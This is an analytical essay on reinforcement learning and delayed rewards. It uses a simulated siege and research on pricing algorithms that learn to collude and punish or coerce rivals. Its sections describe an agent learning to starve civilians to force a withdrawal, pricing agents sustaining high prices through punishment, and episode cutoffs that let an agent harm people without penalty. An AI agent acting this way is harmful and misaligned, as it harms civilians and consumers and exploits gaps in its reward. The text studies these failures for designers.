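A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of under two minutes at one decision a second, about four days at one an hour, and more than three months at one a day. An agent with that discount factor would find a bombing campaign like the one in Kosovo worth attempting if it acted once a day, but not if it acted once an hour. At one decision a second, the discount factor needed for a campaign as long as Rolling Thunder is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic, which is common in training code, rounds it to exactly 1.

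These thresholds are somewhat too high for a bombing campaign because they are calculated as if nearly all the cost came at the start. If the same total cost were spread evenly over Kosovo's 71 days, the daily threshold would fall from 0.978 to about 0.964, because the agent would discount its later losses too.

### The simulated adversary

This history affects an agent in a simulator only through the rule that decides when its adversary gives in. One designer might give the garrison a morale score that falls as civilians go hungry, and have it withdraw when the score reaches zero. That rule creates a reward for coercion and sets its delay. Another designer, following Pape, might have the garrison withdraw only when it can no longer hold the town. Starving the civilians would then gain the agent nothing, but cutting off ammunition might. If the garrison is scripted to fight to the end whatever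 happens, no discount factor or training method will produce coercion.

Designers could defend very different rules from the same evidence. If one designer takes Horowitz and Reiter's 36 per cent as the amount by which the siege's blockade raises the chance of withdrawal, the blockade is worthwhile at any discount factor above about 0.9935. Another might use the difference between the two rows of Pape's conventional cases, which is zero, and the blockade would then not be worthwhile at any discount factor.

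A designer can also accidentally build in a payoff for starving civilians. If the garrison and the townspeople share one food store, and the garrison leaves when it is empty, an agent can learn to turn back food convoys even though the designer never meant civilian hunger to matter. Giving the soldiers a separate store would show whether the townspeople's hunger contributes to the payoff.

If an agent learns to starve the town, it can connect a withdrawal with much earlier acts, but this doesn't show that starving towns works outside the simulator. If the agent fails to learn this, its horizon may be too short, or the garrison may never yield. To distinguish these explanations, designers can run the simulation before training, many times with a scripted blockade and many times without one, and count the withdrawals.

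## Pricing algorithms that learn to punish rivals

In the siege model only the besieger learned, because the garrison followed a fixed rule. Economists have run many experiments in which both sides learn, with algorithms setting the prices of competing firms. Suppose two firms sell similar goods at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it wins customers and earns more for a while. The other can respond by cutting its own price, which starts a price war in which both earn less than before. This response is profitable for the second firm only if the first keeps its price high afterwards. That restraint is the concession the second firm seeks. In Schelling's terms, seeking it is mostly deterrence, since the aim is to stop the rival from undercutting again.

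### Two learners and fifteen prices

An influential early study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), put two Q-learning algorithms in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate and had no prior information about demand. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every situation. Each firm could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price alone. Each algorithm based its choice only on the two prices from the previous period, which gives 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 entries. The discount factor, δ, was 0.95, so the effective horizon was 20 periods.

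After charging price a in situation s, earning profit π and arriving in situation s′, the algorithm updates one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over every price a′ the algorithm could charge next, and α is the learning rate. This is one-step bootstrapping, the slow method from the siege. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once the preferred price in every situation had not changed for 100,000 periods. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

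The outcome measure was profit gain, which is 0 per cent at competitive profits and 100 per cent at monopoly profits. The average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed.

High prices could also come from bad learning, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether the algorithms punished price cuts. After a session had settled, they forced one algorithm to undercut the other for one period, then let both play on as they had learned. The other algorithm cut its price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the firm that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases. For example, where both firms had been charging 1.78, the other firm dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut, and the firm that had been forced to cut lost 3 to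 4 per cent of its discounted profits. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which would not happen if the system were simply drifting back to its resting point.

Credit assignment is far easier in this pricing problem than in the siege. Each algorithm receives its profit every period, the loss from undercutting begins one period later, and the whole punishment fits within the 20-period horizon. One-step updates have to propagate the loss back only a few steps, compared with 200 for the first convoy.

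Punishing also costs the punisher very little at the time. Under the demand in this experiment, a firm that expects its rival to charge 1.54 earns about 0.25 by matching that price and about 0.19 by staying at 1.78, so it would cut its price even if it cared only about the present period. Only the firm tempted to undercut has to look ahead. A besieger, by contrast, has to pay for its blockade and wait for the return. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learner can learn to yield to harm that arrives later, but weaker evidence that it would learn to accept a loss to inflict it.

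### Changing the discount factor

Theory predicts how patient the firms need to be. Suppose both charge the monopoly price until one of them undercuts, and the competitive price for ever after. This strategy is called grim trigger. A firm that sticks to the high price earns the monopoly profit πM every period. A firm that undercuts earns a larger profit πD once and the competitive profit πN from then on. Restraint pays when

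πM / (1 − δ) ≥ πD + δ · πN / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (πD − πM) / (πD − πN)

In this market, each firm's profit is 0.3375 under full collusion (πM), 0.2229 under competition (πN) and about 0.412 when it makes the best one-period deviation from collusion (πD). The threshold discount factor is therefore about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put it at about 0.4.

As the discount factor δ was lowered to 0.35, the profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Little of that 16 per cent need reflect collusion, because firms that rounded the competitive price up to the next available price would already score about 12 per cent. The decline began well above the threshold below which grim trigger can no longer sustain the monopoly price.

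Two parts of the curve don't fit the theory. The gain rises again slightly as δ drops below 0.35, and it falls as δ gets very close to 1.

The rise at low discount factors and the fall near 1 both depend on how fast the table changes. When a price leads back to the same situation, as when both firms keep their prices unchanged, each visit changes the estimate by α[π − (1 − δ)Q]. This closes a fraction α(1 − δ) of the gap between the estimate and its final value. With a learning rate of 0.15, halving the gap takes about 7 visits at δ = 0.35, 92 at δ = 0.95 and 4,600 at δ = 0.999. Calvano and colleagues use the weight α(1 − δ) to explain the rise, since fast updating can make an algorithm lose what it has learned too quickly while its rival is still experimenting. They describe the fall as a similar problem and a known failure of Q-learning. Near 1, the estimates change so slowly that exploration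 may end before they are useful.

In *Artificial Collusion*, a critique published by the Tinbergen Institute, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) look more closely at discount factors (δ) near 1. With the original 15 prices, the gain declined as δ approached 1 but stayed above 70 per cent, partly because most of those prices lie above the competitive one. When they spread the prices evenly around the competitive price, the gain fell much further. They also built a version with only two prices, competitive and monopoly, in which they could identify every strategy exactly. In that version, the share of sessions that ended in mutual punishment strategies went to zero as δ approached 1, and making exploration ten times longer did not prevent this.

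A longer horizon can therefore make punishment more worthwhile but also stop a learner from finding it. This isn't reliable protection, because the defect is specific to this kind of table and a different algorithm can avoid it. The sweep changed both firms' discount factors together, so it can't show directly which firm's patience mattered.

### Learning against a rival that acts at random

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the algorithms took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices began to rise well before then. Learning was this slow partly because a Q-learner updates one table entry at a time, and partly because of how the rival behaved early in training. The delay between act and consequence is a single period, so it can't explain the slowness.

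*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) points out that an algorithm cannot learn to collude while its rival is choosing prices at random. The rival's next price doesn't depend on anything the algorithm did, so punishing the rival has no effect on its later prices. The best reply is the price that earns the most on average against random prices, about 1.58 in this market.

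Den Boer and colleagues had already proved a general version. For every discount factor below 1, there is a level of exploration above which the only stable pair of strategies contains no punishment. In their two-price market with δ = 0.95, grim trigger becomes stable only when each firm's exploration rate has dropped below about 52 per cent. Under a more forgiving strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, a firm charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price if they differed, so one round of punishment is followed by a return to the high price. This strategy becomes stable only when the rate is below 29 per cent. In their simulations, exploration fell to these two rates at periods 6,633 and 12,308, and hardly any pair of algorithms adopted either strategy before it became stable.

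By then the algorithms were also experimenting less often. Once two firms have learned to charge the low price, both usually have to try the high price by chance in the same period before either can discover that it is profitable. The chance of that was about 2 per cent per period when win-stay, lose-shift first became stable, and less than 0.01 per cent by period 40,000. When den Boer and colleagues made exploration fade ten times faster, the share of sessions reaching one of the two punishing strategies fell from 46 to 16 per cent.

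Here too, optimistic starting values work better than random experiments as a way to explore. In one variant, Calvano and colleagues switched random exploration off and started every table entry at a high value. Each price an algorithm tried then did worse than its entry predicted, so the algorithm moved on to another. These algorithms colluded almost perfectly.

The siege model left out this obstacle. If designers train the besieger and the garrison together from scratch, the garrison at first stays or leaves at random, so starving the town doesn't make it more likely to withdraw. The besieger may learn that blockades waste fuel before the garrison learns to respond to them. Coercion is easier to learn against a garrison scripted to react to hunger from the first episode.

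The strategies the algorithms learn are also specific to the opponent they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered to somewhat below 85 per cent in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### Is it punishment?

Den Boer and colleagues doubt that the original experiment showed what it claimed. In their two-price market, both firms ended up charging the high price about 75 per cent of the time, but in more than half of the sessions they had not learned punishing strategies that were best replies to each other. High prices often resulted from incomplete learning.

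They also built an example that passes the forced-deviation test without being a collusive equilibrium. Both firms charge the high price except after firm A has undercut firm B. If an experimenter forces A to undercut B, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, and A loses money from the cut as long as δ is above about 0.27. This looks like punishment followed by reconciliation, but B is not playing its best reply, because it could undercut A forever without any response from A.

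This is a fair objection to the claim that the two algorithms had reached a collusive equilibrium. It is a weaker objection to the claim that one of them had learned to coerce, because B does punish A in this example, and A earns more by not cutting its price. Coercion requires only one side to threaten punishment, and forcing each firm in turn to cut its price would show which side that was.

Calvano and colleagues report two other results that suggest punishment contributed to the high prices. Algorithms without memory, which cannot respond to a rival's last price, made only slightly more than competitive profits. Across settings, the harshness of the punishment and the profit gain had a correlation of 0.76. Neither result proves that punishment sustained high prices in any particular session.

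Another objection is that firms might not want such an algorithm. With δ = 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to its discounted profits. The algorithms took at least 400,000 periods to settle, so the gains from collusion are worth almost nothing when discounted to the first day. A competitor could also do better with other software. At δ = 0.9999, den Boer and colleagues replaced one of the two Q-learners with Exp3, a standard algorithm that keeps no record of its rival's prices. The remaining Q-learner's gain, discounted over the whole run, fell from 49 to 26 per cent.

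Those points matter for a firm that has to learn in a live market and loses money while it learns. They matter much less for an agent trained in simulation, because its developers don't discount the training episodes and care only about the final policy. There, δ limits how far ahead the finished agent looks, and the 850,000 periods take only computing time, which Calvano and colleagues put at a few seconds of processor time per session.

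Frick responds to the objection that learning is too slow by testing a newer algorithm, the soft actor-critic. It uses one neural network to estimate values and another to choose prices, so a single observation also changes its estimates for similar prices. Frick's version maximises average profit per period without a discount factor, which avoids the problems that arise near δ = 1. In 100 runs in the same market, some pairs reached high prices backed by punishment within about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years if prices are set hourly.

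The results are mixed. Only 36 per cent of the forced cuts that Frick tested were unprofitable, and the average profit gain was about 30 per cent, less than the 40 per cent two firms would get from random pricing. The 36 per cent is weak evidence by itself, because it was 41 per cent at period 10,000, when prices were still near the competitive level. The price paths in the sessions that passed the test are more persuasive, because a cut brought one period of punishment and then a gradual return. In most of the other sessions, undercutting gained only hundredths of a per cent.

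Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another widely used method. It reached profit gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did, so no coercion was involved. An observer who saw only the prices would have judged these runs the clearest success.

### Coercing a rival that doesn't look ahead

In all these experiments, the firm that might undercut has to either care about later periods or be bad at optimising. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), a working paper that has since been revised, shows how a firm can coerce a rival that does not care about later periods.

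In the model, one of two firms has a fast pricing algorithm. A period is the time the other, slower firm must wait between price changes. Both firms set a price at the start of the period, and the fast firm's algorithm then reacts to the slow firm's price. Let s be the share of the period that remains after the reaction. If the slow firm can change its price once an hour and the fast firm every 15 minutes, s is three quarters. The fast firm also commits to a rule that it can't easily change between periods.

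The rule names a target price for the rival. If the rival charges it, the algorithm leaves its own price alone. If the rival charges anything else, the algorithm switches to whatever price earns the fast firm most against it. The slow firm cares only about the present period, and it will comply if

profit at the target ≥ (1 − s) · profit before the reaction + s · profit after the reaction

for every other price it could choose. There is no discount factor in this condition. The punishment arrives before the rival's next decision, so even a completely short-sighted rival takes it into account.

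Brown and MacKay work through an example with no production costs, in which each firm's sales equal 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. In the table, the firm with the speed advantage reacts immediately (s = 1), and the commitment is complete.

| Fast firm has | Fast firm's price | Rival's price | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
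| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Full collusion, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Speed and commitment each do little alone. Speed brings the threatened punishment within the rival's short horizon. Without it, a rival facing a price of 1.93 would cut its own to 1.31 and earn 1.29 in that period instead of 0.76. The fast firm also needs commitment, because otherwise it would give in to the temptation to undercut its rival. With the rival at 2.15, it could drop its price to 1.38 and earn about 1.43 instead of 1.21.

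The rival gets 0.76, exactly what it would get from its best way of defying the fast firm. Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma likewise leaves the victim only just willing to give in. Patience still matters in the model because commitment is defined as the fast firm's own discount factor multiplied by the probability that it remains bound to its rule. An impatient firm would therefore be less able to coerce its rival.

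The rival doesn't need to know that the rule exists. In an extension, Brown and MacKay make the rival a naive learner, which treats other agents as a fixed part of its environment and nudges its price in whatever direction has been raising its profit. The fast firm uses a simpler rule and charges a constant fraction of the rival's price. When the rival tries a lower price, the algorithm lowers its own, so the experiment looks like a failure. The algorithm also follows price increases. If the reaction covers half the period, the rival's profit appears to peak at a price of 1.33, when the competitive price is 1. Brown and MacKay report that simulated outcomes converge rapidly to the coercive equilibrium. It is enough for this learner that the punishment varies with its price, whereas Schelling thought that people must know what would make the pain stop.

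Brown and MacKay derived the fast firm's best rule mathematically, from full knowledge of demand, rather than training its algorithm by trial and error. Their model shows that coercing a short-sighted opponent can be very profitable, but leaves open whether a reinforcement learner would discover how to do it. Such a learner would at least have an easier task than the besieger, because each punishment takes effect within one period and profits arrive continuously. A besieger can't make hunger set in that quickly. An agent that could cut off a town's electricity and restore it between two of the garrison's decisions would be more like the fast firm.

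There is little evidence from real markets. In an interview reported by Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive*, MacKay thought it quite possible that several industries work this way and named online retailers and petrol stations, but said the research had not looked into which companies do it. The nearest known case is an allegation by the US Federal Trade Commission, described by Schwartz (2026) in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms*, that Amazon built a tool called Project Nessie to predict whether other online shops would follow an Amazon price increase. Making that prediction is different from punishing shops that don't follow.

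### Rivals, customers and civilians

A price war harms the firm whose behaviour it is meant to change. That firm's algorithm receives the lost profit as its own reward in the same period, so ordinary learning is enough to change its pricing. Starving a besieged town, by contrast, harms people who don't decide whether the garrison leaves. Their hunger affects the commander's decision only if he cares about them, answers to someone who does, or eats from the same food supply. If the garrison is also a learning agent and its reward ignores the townspeople, it won't learn to give in because of their hunger, and the besieger will never receive a payoff from coercion to learn from.

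Customers, the bystanders in a price war, benefit from low prices while it lasts and suffer when the threat succeeds and prices stay high. In Brown and MacKay's model, a sufficiently fast and committed firm can leave them worse off than a cartel would. Civilians in a siege, by contrast, suffer during the punishment and get relief when the other side concedes. If their threats always worked, neither a pricing algorithm nor a besieger would have to carry them out. But a besieger that learns by trial and error has to starve some towns first, and the garrison may have to live through several blockades before it learns to leave early.

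An experiment closer to the siege would add a third firm to the market. One algorithm could reduce the third firm's profits, at some cost to itself, but could not reduce its rival's. If the rival's reward were only its own profits, the threat should fail at every discount factor. Researchers could then subtract a share of the third firm's losses from the rival's reward and measure how large that share must be before the first algorithm learns to harm the third firm.

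## Learning when the episode has a fixed end

The pricing algorithms of Calvano and colleagues competed in the same market indefinitely, so rivals could always punish a price cut in later periods. Many markets and most simulations stop at a fixed time. In the siege model, a reset at step 150 made coercion worthless because the garrison would not have left until step 200. But a known end can also undermine threats that have plenty of time to work.

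### Backward induction

Suppose two firms know that they will set prices for exactly 20 periods. Nobody can punish a price cut in period 20, because there is no period 21, so both firms charge the competitive price then, whatever happened before. In period 19, each firm therefore knows that its rival will charge the competitive price next, whether or not it cuts its own price now. Since a cut in period 19 can't be punished either, both firms charge the competitive price then too. The same reasoning applies to period 18, then to period 17, and so on back to the start. Economists call this argument backward induction.

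*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves that a donor maximizing its own return refuses at every step of a game with a fixed end, where it can help someone else at each step by giving up c of its own reward. At the last step, helping earns −c and refusing earns 0, so the donor refuses. At any earlier step, if everyone will refuse from the next step on, the donor's present choice doesn't affect its later return, so it again compares −c with 0 and refuses. The proof works for any discount factor, so a more patient donor also refuses.

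Punishment fails to deter undercutting even when it would be large enough. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, undercutting the monopoly price gains a firm about 0.075 once, and each period of competitive prices costs it about 0.115. One period of punishment would outweigh the gain if the rival charged the competitive price only in response to undercutting, but in the last period the rival will charge that price anyway.

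A siege can unravel in the same way. At the last step, the besieger loses something by turning back a convoy and can no longer win a concession, so if it optimises, it lets the convoy through. A garrison that expects this has no reason to concede at the step before. This argument requires the besieger to lose something by turning back convoys. Otherwise, its threat can remain credible even at the last step. The garrison must also reason about what the besieger will do next. The scripted garrison in the siege model instead leaves because the town is hungry, so a fixed end protects that town only if the withdrawal would come too late to count.

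### Two sellers and a departure date

In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) trained algorithms in a market modelled on airline tickets. Two sellers each have 8,800 units to sell over 20 periods, and anything unsold at the end is worthless. In each period they see the previous prices, the remaining stocks and the time, then choose among 15 prices. The competitive price is 1.693 and the monopoly price is 1.925. If both charged the monopoly price, they would earn about 11 per cent more than by competing.

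They trained 100 pairs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Frick had also tried, and 100 with the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-learner's table with a neural network. Both kinds of agent first learned to compete, while their rivals were still acting mostly at random, and then raised their prices together. On a profit-gain scale like that of Calvano and colleagues, but running from 0 to 1, PPO averaged 0.43 over the last tenth of training and DQN 0.23. Backward induction predicts 0. Because the possible gain was small, these scores correspond to profits only about 5 and 2.5 per cent above the competitive level.

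Within an episode, the DQN agents raised their prices gradually and then both undercut near the end. They had learned that a late price cut goes unpunished, but not that the same reasoning, applied backward one period at a time, favors undercutting from the first period. The PPO agents started with high prices and slowly undercut each other.

To test for punishment, Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to cut its price in period 1 or period 9. The other agent reacted only slightly, and both soon returned to their usual prices. Over the whole episode, the reaction cancelled the first agent's gain from cutting but added no loss, so it was barely a deterrent. The rival lost 0.2 per cent. Even the later cut left 11 periods for a response, so this test doesn't show what happens when few periods remain.

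They also examined which price a trained DQN agent preferred after every combination of previous prices. When a rival cut its price, the agent always went below the previous price level, and it cut further near the end of the episode. These larger late cuts may not be punishment, because an agent that had simply begun to compete would also charge less. The evidence of punishment is even weaker for PPO agents, which earned higher profits but seemed to punish little and tended to reset their prices after a rival's cut.

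A forced price cut is a limited test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated it on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market without an end date, and the cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. They then froze each agent's policy and calculated the most profitable plan for its rival, which raised the rival's profits by 17.5 per cent on average. The gain was 10.4 per cent in a further five pairs trained until their policies had settled. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, forcing an agent to raise its price also made its rival charge less. If a rival charges less after a price rise as well as after a cut, its response gives the agent little reason to prefer one to the other.

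Friedrich and colleagues also varied the length of the episode, training 40 pairs at each setting. Longer episodes increased collusion for both methods, and they attribute this to the greater opportunity to punish. The DQN agents' prices converged less reliably as episodes grew longer.

### Why threats survive a known end

A firm loses very little profit by ignoring the last period. Suppose both firms in the market of Calvano and colleagues charge the monopoly price for 20 periods, each ready to compete for the rest of the game if the other cuts its price. A firm that deviates gains most by cutting its price in period 20, which adds 0.075, or 1.1 per cent, to its total profit of 6.75. In a game of 200 periods, the gain would be 0.11 per cent. Roy Radner showed in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) that firms content with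 nearly optimal replies can keep a cartel going for any given duration, if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. A learner whose estimates are off by about one per cent may behave like one of these firms even if nobody designed it to.

A learner also has to discover the argument one period at a time. Cutting the price in period 20 is easy to learn because the extra profit is immediate. Cutting it in period 19 becomes the better choice only after the rival has learned to cut in period 20, and each earlier period depends on the next in the same way. Exploration declines while this learning takes place. Friedrich and colleagues think that agents are unlikely to discover the whole argument through largely random exploration.

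Hiding the clock reduced collusion in the experiment, lowering the score from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DQN. One might expect the opposite, since an agent that can't tell when the end is coming can't plan a final price cut. However, the agents could still see their remaining stock, which gave them a fair idea of the time.

Cooperation between people also unravels slowly. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined five earlier experiments with a new one. Players learned to cooperate up to some round, as long as their partner did, and to defect after it. That round moved earlier with experience, but very slowly. Longer games produced more cooperation, which Embrey and colleagues attribute to the greater value of cooperating in them, rather than to the usual explanation that players have trouble reasoning back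 through many rounds. When they lengthened the game but adjusted the payoffs to keep that value constant, first-round cooperation stayed about the same. Episode length may likewise affect the pricing agents because more is at stake in longer episodes.

Cooperation does not always unravel completely. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. The first defection moved to earlier rounds for about a week and then stopped shifting. Nearly 40 per cent of the players kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, although it cost them money, and this made it worthwhile for the others to cooperate for most of the game.

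Better learners would therefore lose the threat only in some circumstances. Two perfect optimisers, each certain that the other is one, should compete from the first period. A perfect optimiser facing an imperfect rival may do better to cooperate until shortly before the end. Improving only one learner might therefore make cooperation break down earlier, but not from the start. A besieger that learns better would coerce a garrison scripted to respond to hunger more effectively.

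Tests of language models don't show a simple link between ability and unravelling. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games, with the length stated in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, which is one step of backward induction. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, came closest to the theoretical prediction, cooperating less than 3 per cent of the time in every round. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. These models read the rules instead of learning the game from reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about trained pricing agents.

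Agents can also fail to collude for reasons unrelated to the deadline. When Friedrich and colleagues trained PPO agents on many episodes in parallel, a common way to speed up training, the agents learned to compete and kept doing so. The researchers attribute this to noisier learning targets, which made it hard for each agent to adapt to the other.

### Deadlines and cutoffs

A flight's departure is part of the problem that a ticket seller has to solve. Many simulated episodes, by contrast, end only because the designers want to reset the simulation and give the agent more varied experience. Pardo and colleagues argue that a learner should treat the two differently. Suppose the agent receives reward r at the final step and v is its estimate of the value of the situation it has reached. The one-step learning target is then

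r, if the episode has truly ended

r + γv, if the designers have only cut it off

Termination usually means a true end to the episode, and truncation means a cutoff. After termination, the value of anything later is zero by definition. When an episode is truncated, the learner bootstraps, so its estimate of what would have followed affects its value estimates for earlier steps.

Programmers often confuse an episode that terminates with one that is cut off. Gym, a widely used library of training environments, used to return a single signal, "done", for both. In July 2022 its developers checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled the difference correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. The library now returns a separate signal for each. Correcting the mistake can take a change to just one variable in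 the learner's code, so a designer could accidentally change whether the agent values concessions after the cutoff.

With a true deadline, the agent also needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap, which earns a reward of 1 but brings a penalty of 1 at every later step. With that input, the agent learns to wait and jump at the last moment, before any penalties arrive. A fixed end can also remove the penalty for harming civilians, as well as the payoff from coercion, so a besieging agent could learn the same timing. If the designers penalise deaths, and people die 100 steps after the food stops, then in a 150-step episode the agent receives no penalty for turning back a convoy after step 50.

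In a small grid world with a three-step limit, Pardo and colleagues found that an agent that couldn't observe how much time was left always set off for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. Its estimates mixed experiences from situations that looked identical but had different amounts of time left. A besieger trained this way might begin starving a town too late for the garrison to withdraw before the episode ends.

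### A withdrawal after the reset

The siege with a 150-step episode shows how much the choice matters. At γ = 0.999, the expected prize of 50 is worth γ^50 · 50, or about 47.6, at step 150. The table assumes the agent values a fed town at zero.

| How the learner treats step 150 | Value it gives a starved town at step 150 | Net value of the blockade at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True end | 0 | −10.0 |
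| Cutoff, with an accurate estimate | 47.6 | 31.0 |
| Cutoff, with an estimate still at its starting value of 0 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Cutoff, with an untrained estimate of 20 | 20 | 7.3 |

If the agent accurately estimates the value of the situation at step 150, the reset gives the town no protection, and the blockade is worth as much as in an unlimited episode. But if every episode starts at step 0 and stops at step 150, no training run contains a withdrawal. The agent never acts from the situation at step 150, so with a simple table it never updates that situation's value, and bootstrapping passes back only the initial value the designers chose.

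Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, bootstrapping at the end of each, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Because hopping is repetitive, the robot's position at step 200 resembles many earlier ones whose consequences it has already seen. But a town that has gone 200 steps without food may be in a state unlike any in the first 150.

Designers can supply the missing experience without intending to teach coercion. Pardo and colleagues recommend randomising the starting situation when short episodes limit exploration. Suppose some episodes begin 100 steps into a siege, with the ten convoys already turned back. The withdrawal then comes at the hundredth step of the episode, well before the cutoff, and the agent learns the value of a starved town at step 150 of the siege. In episodes that start from the beginning, bootstrapping at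 the cutoff carries that value back towards the first convoy. The agent can then learn that the whole blockade is worthwhile, although no single episode contains both the first convoy and the withdrawal. A Monte Carlo learner that stops adding up rewards at the cutoff could not learn this.

Experience with other towns might have a similar effect. If some garrisons surrender after 80 steps, a neural network may assign a high value to any starving town, including one whose garrison would hold out past the reset. That estimate could be wrong. At γ = 0.999, an overestimate of about 12 at the cutoff is enough to make the blockade look worthwhile, even if the garrison would never leave. When every episode stops at step 150, the agent never observes the outcome that would correct the error.

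## Moving a delayed reward back to its cause

Bootstrapping passes the value of a withdrawal back towards the first convoy through every step in between. A learner could instead work out which acts earned the reward and be rewarded when it performs them. RUDDER, released in 2018 and published in final form in 2019, was an early method for doing this. Newer methods have overtaken it, but several that train language-model agents still use its central idea.

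### Paying for changes in a forecast

Arjona-Medina and colleagues traced both the bias that temporal-difference learning is slow to correct and the high variance of Monte Carlo estimates to future reward. If each reward arrived at the same step as the action that caused it, the agent could learn an action's value by averaging its immediate rewards.

Their example is a watch repairer who wants to know whether one brand is worth repairing. Delivery costs vary with the weather, regardless of brand. A repairer who has learned from past deliveries how much bad weather adds can subtract that amount and judge the brand from far fewer repairs.

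RUDDER trains a network with a memory for sequences, called an LSTM, to forecast an episode's total return at every step from what has happened so far. It learns from completed episodes, so the right answer is always known. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) writes the training loss as the squared error of the last forecast plus a weighted average of the squared errors at every step, which pushes the network to recognise an outcome early. The agent's new reward is then

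reward at step t = forecast after step t − forecast after step t − 1

The differences between successive forecasts of the return add up to the final forecast, and a correction at the end covers any gap between that forecast and the actual return. Each episode therefore keeps its total reward, so without discounting the best policy stays the same.

In the siege with γ = 1, the penalties stay where they are. An agent that picks at random among five actions turns back each convoy with probability 1/5. An accurate forecast of the withdrawal reward starts near zero, then reaches 2 after the agent turns back eight convoys in a row, 10 after nine and 50 after ten. The agent receives each change in the forecast as reward, so it immediately gains 40 for turning back the tenth convoy or loses 10 for letting it through. At step 200 it gains or loses another 50, depending on whether the garrison leaves.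 After a full blockade, these final gains and losses average zero.

Turning back the first convoy earns the agent only 0.00002, because a random agent will almost certainly spoil the blockade later. At this stage, only the last three convoys are worth turning back, given the penalty of 1 for each. Once the agent reliably turns those back, the seventh becomes worthwhile, then the sixth, and so on to the first. RUDDER removes the wait of 190 steps between the blockade and the withdrawal, but the agent still has to learn the blockade from the last convoy to the first.

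A network can also forecast accurately and still assign credit to the wrong steps. By step 199, an empty storehouse may predict the withdrawal as well as the whole history of convoys does. A network that relies on the storehouse will not credit the acts that emptied it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and counter it by giving the network only the changes between consecutive steps, so that it has to store the events themselves.

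### Bombs, trees and bowling

One of their three artificial tests closely resembles the siege. An agent on a grid starts some distance from a bomb. Each move towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each move away brings a small reward, but an agent that has reached the bomb has a one-half probability of receiving 1,000 at the end of the episode. The researchers counted the episodes each method needed to reach 90 per cent of the best expected return, taking the median of 100 trials. RUDDER needed the fewest episodes at every delay, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially as the delay increased.

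In the second test, only the agent's first choice mattered, and chance then added unrelated amounts to the final reward. In the third, the right two opening moves gave a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at step 20, while any other opening gave 50 immediately. RUDDER did better than the other methods in both tests. These tests required little exploration, though: a random agent makes the right opening moves in the third about once in 16 episodes, compared with once in 9.8 million for the siege.

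Adding RUDDER to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raised the final score in 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered it in the other 23. The gains were much larger in four games that the researchers singled out for their delayed rewards.

| Game | Delay in frames | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
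| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

Each score averages only three training runs, but the differences are large. The near-even split across all 52 games suggests that redistribution helps mainly in games where delay is the obstacle. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards and that the LSTM struggles with extremely long sequences.

### Memory and hindsight

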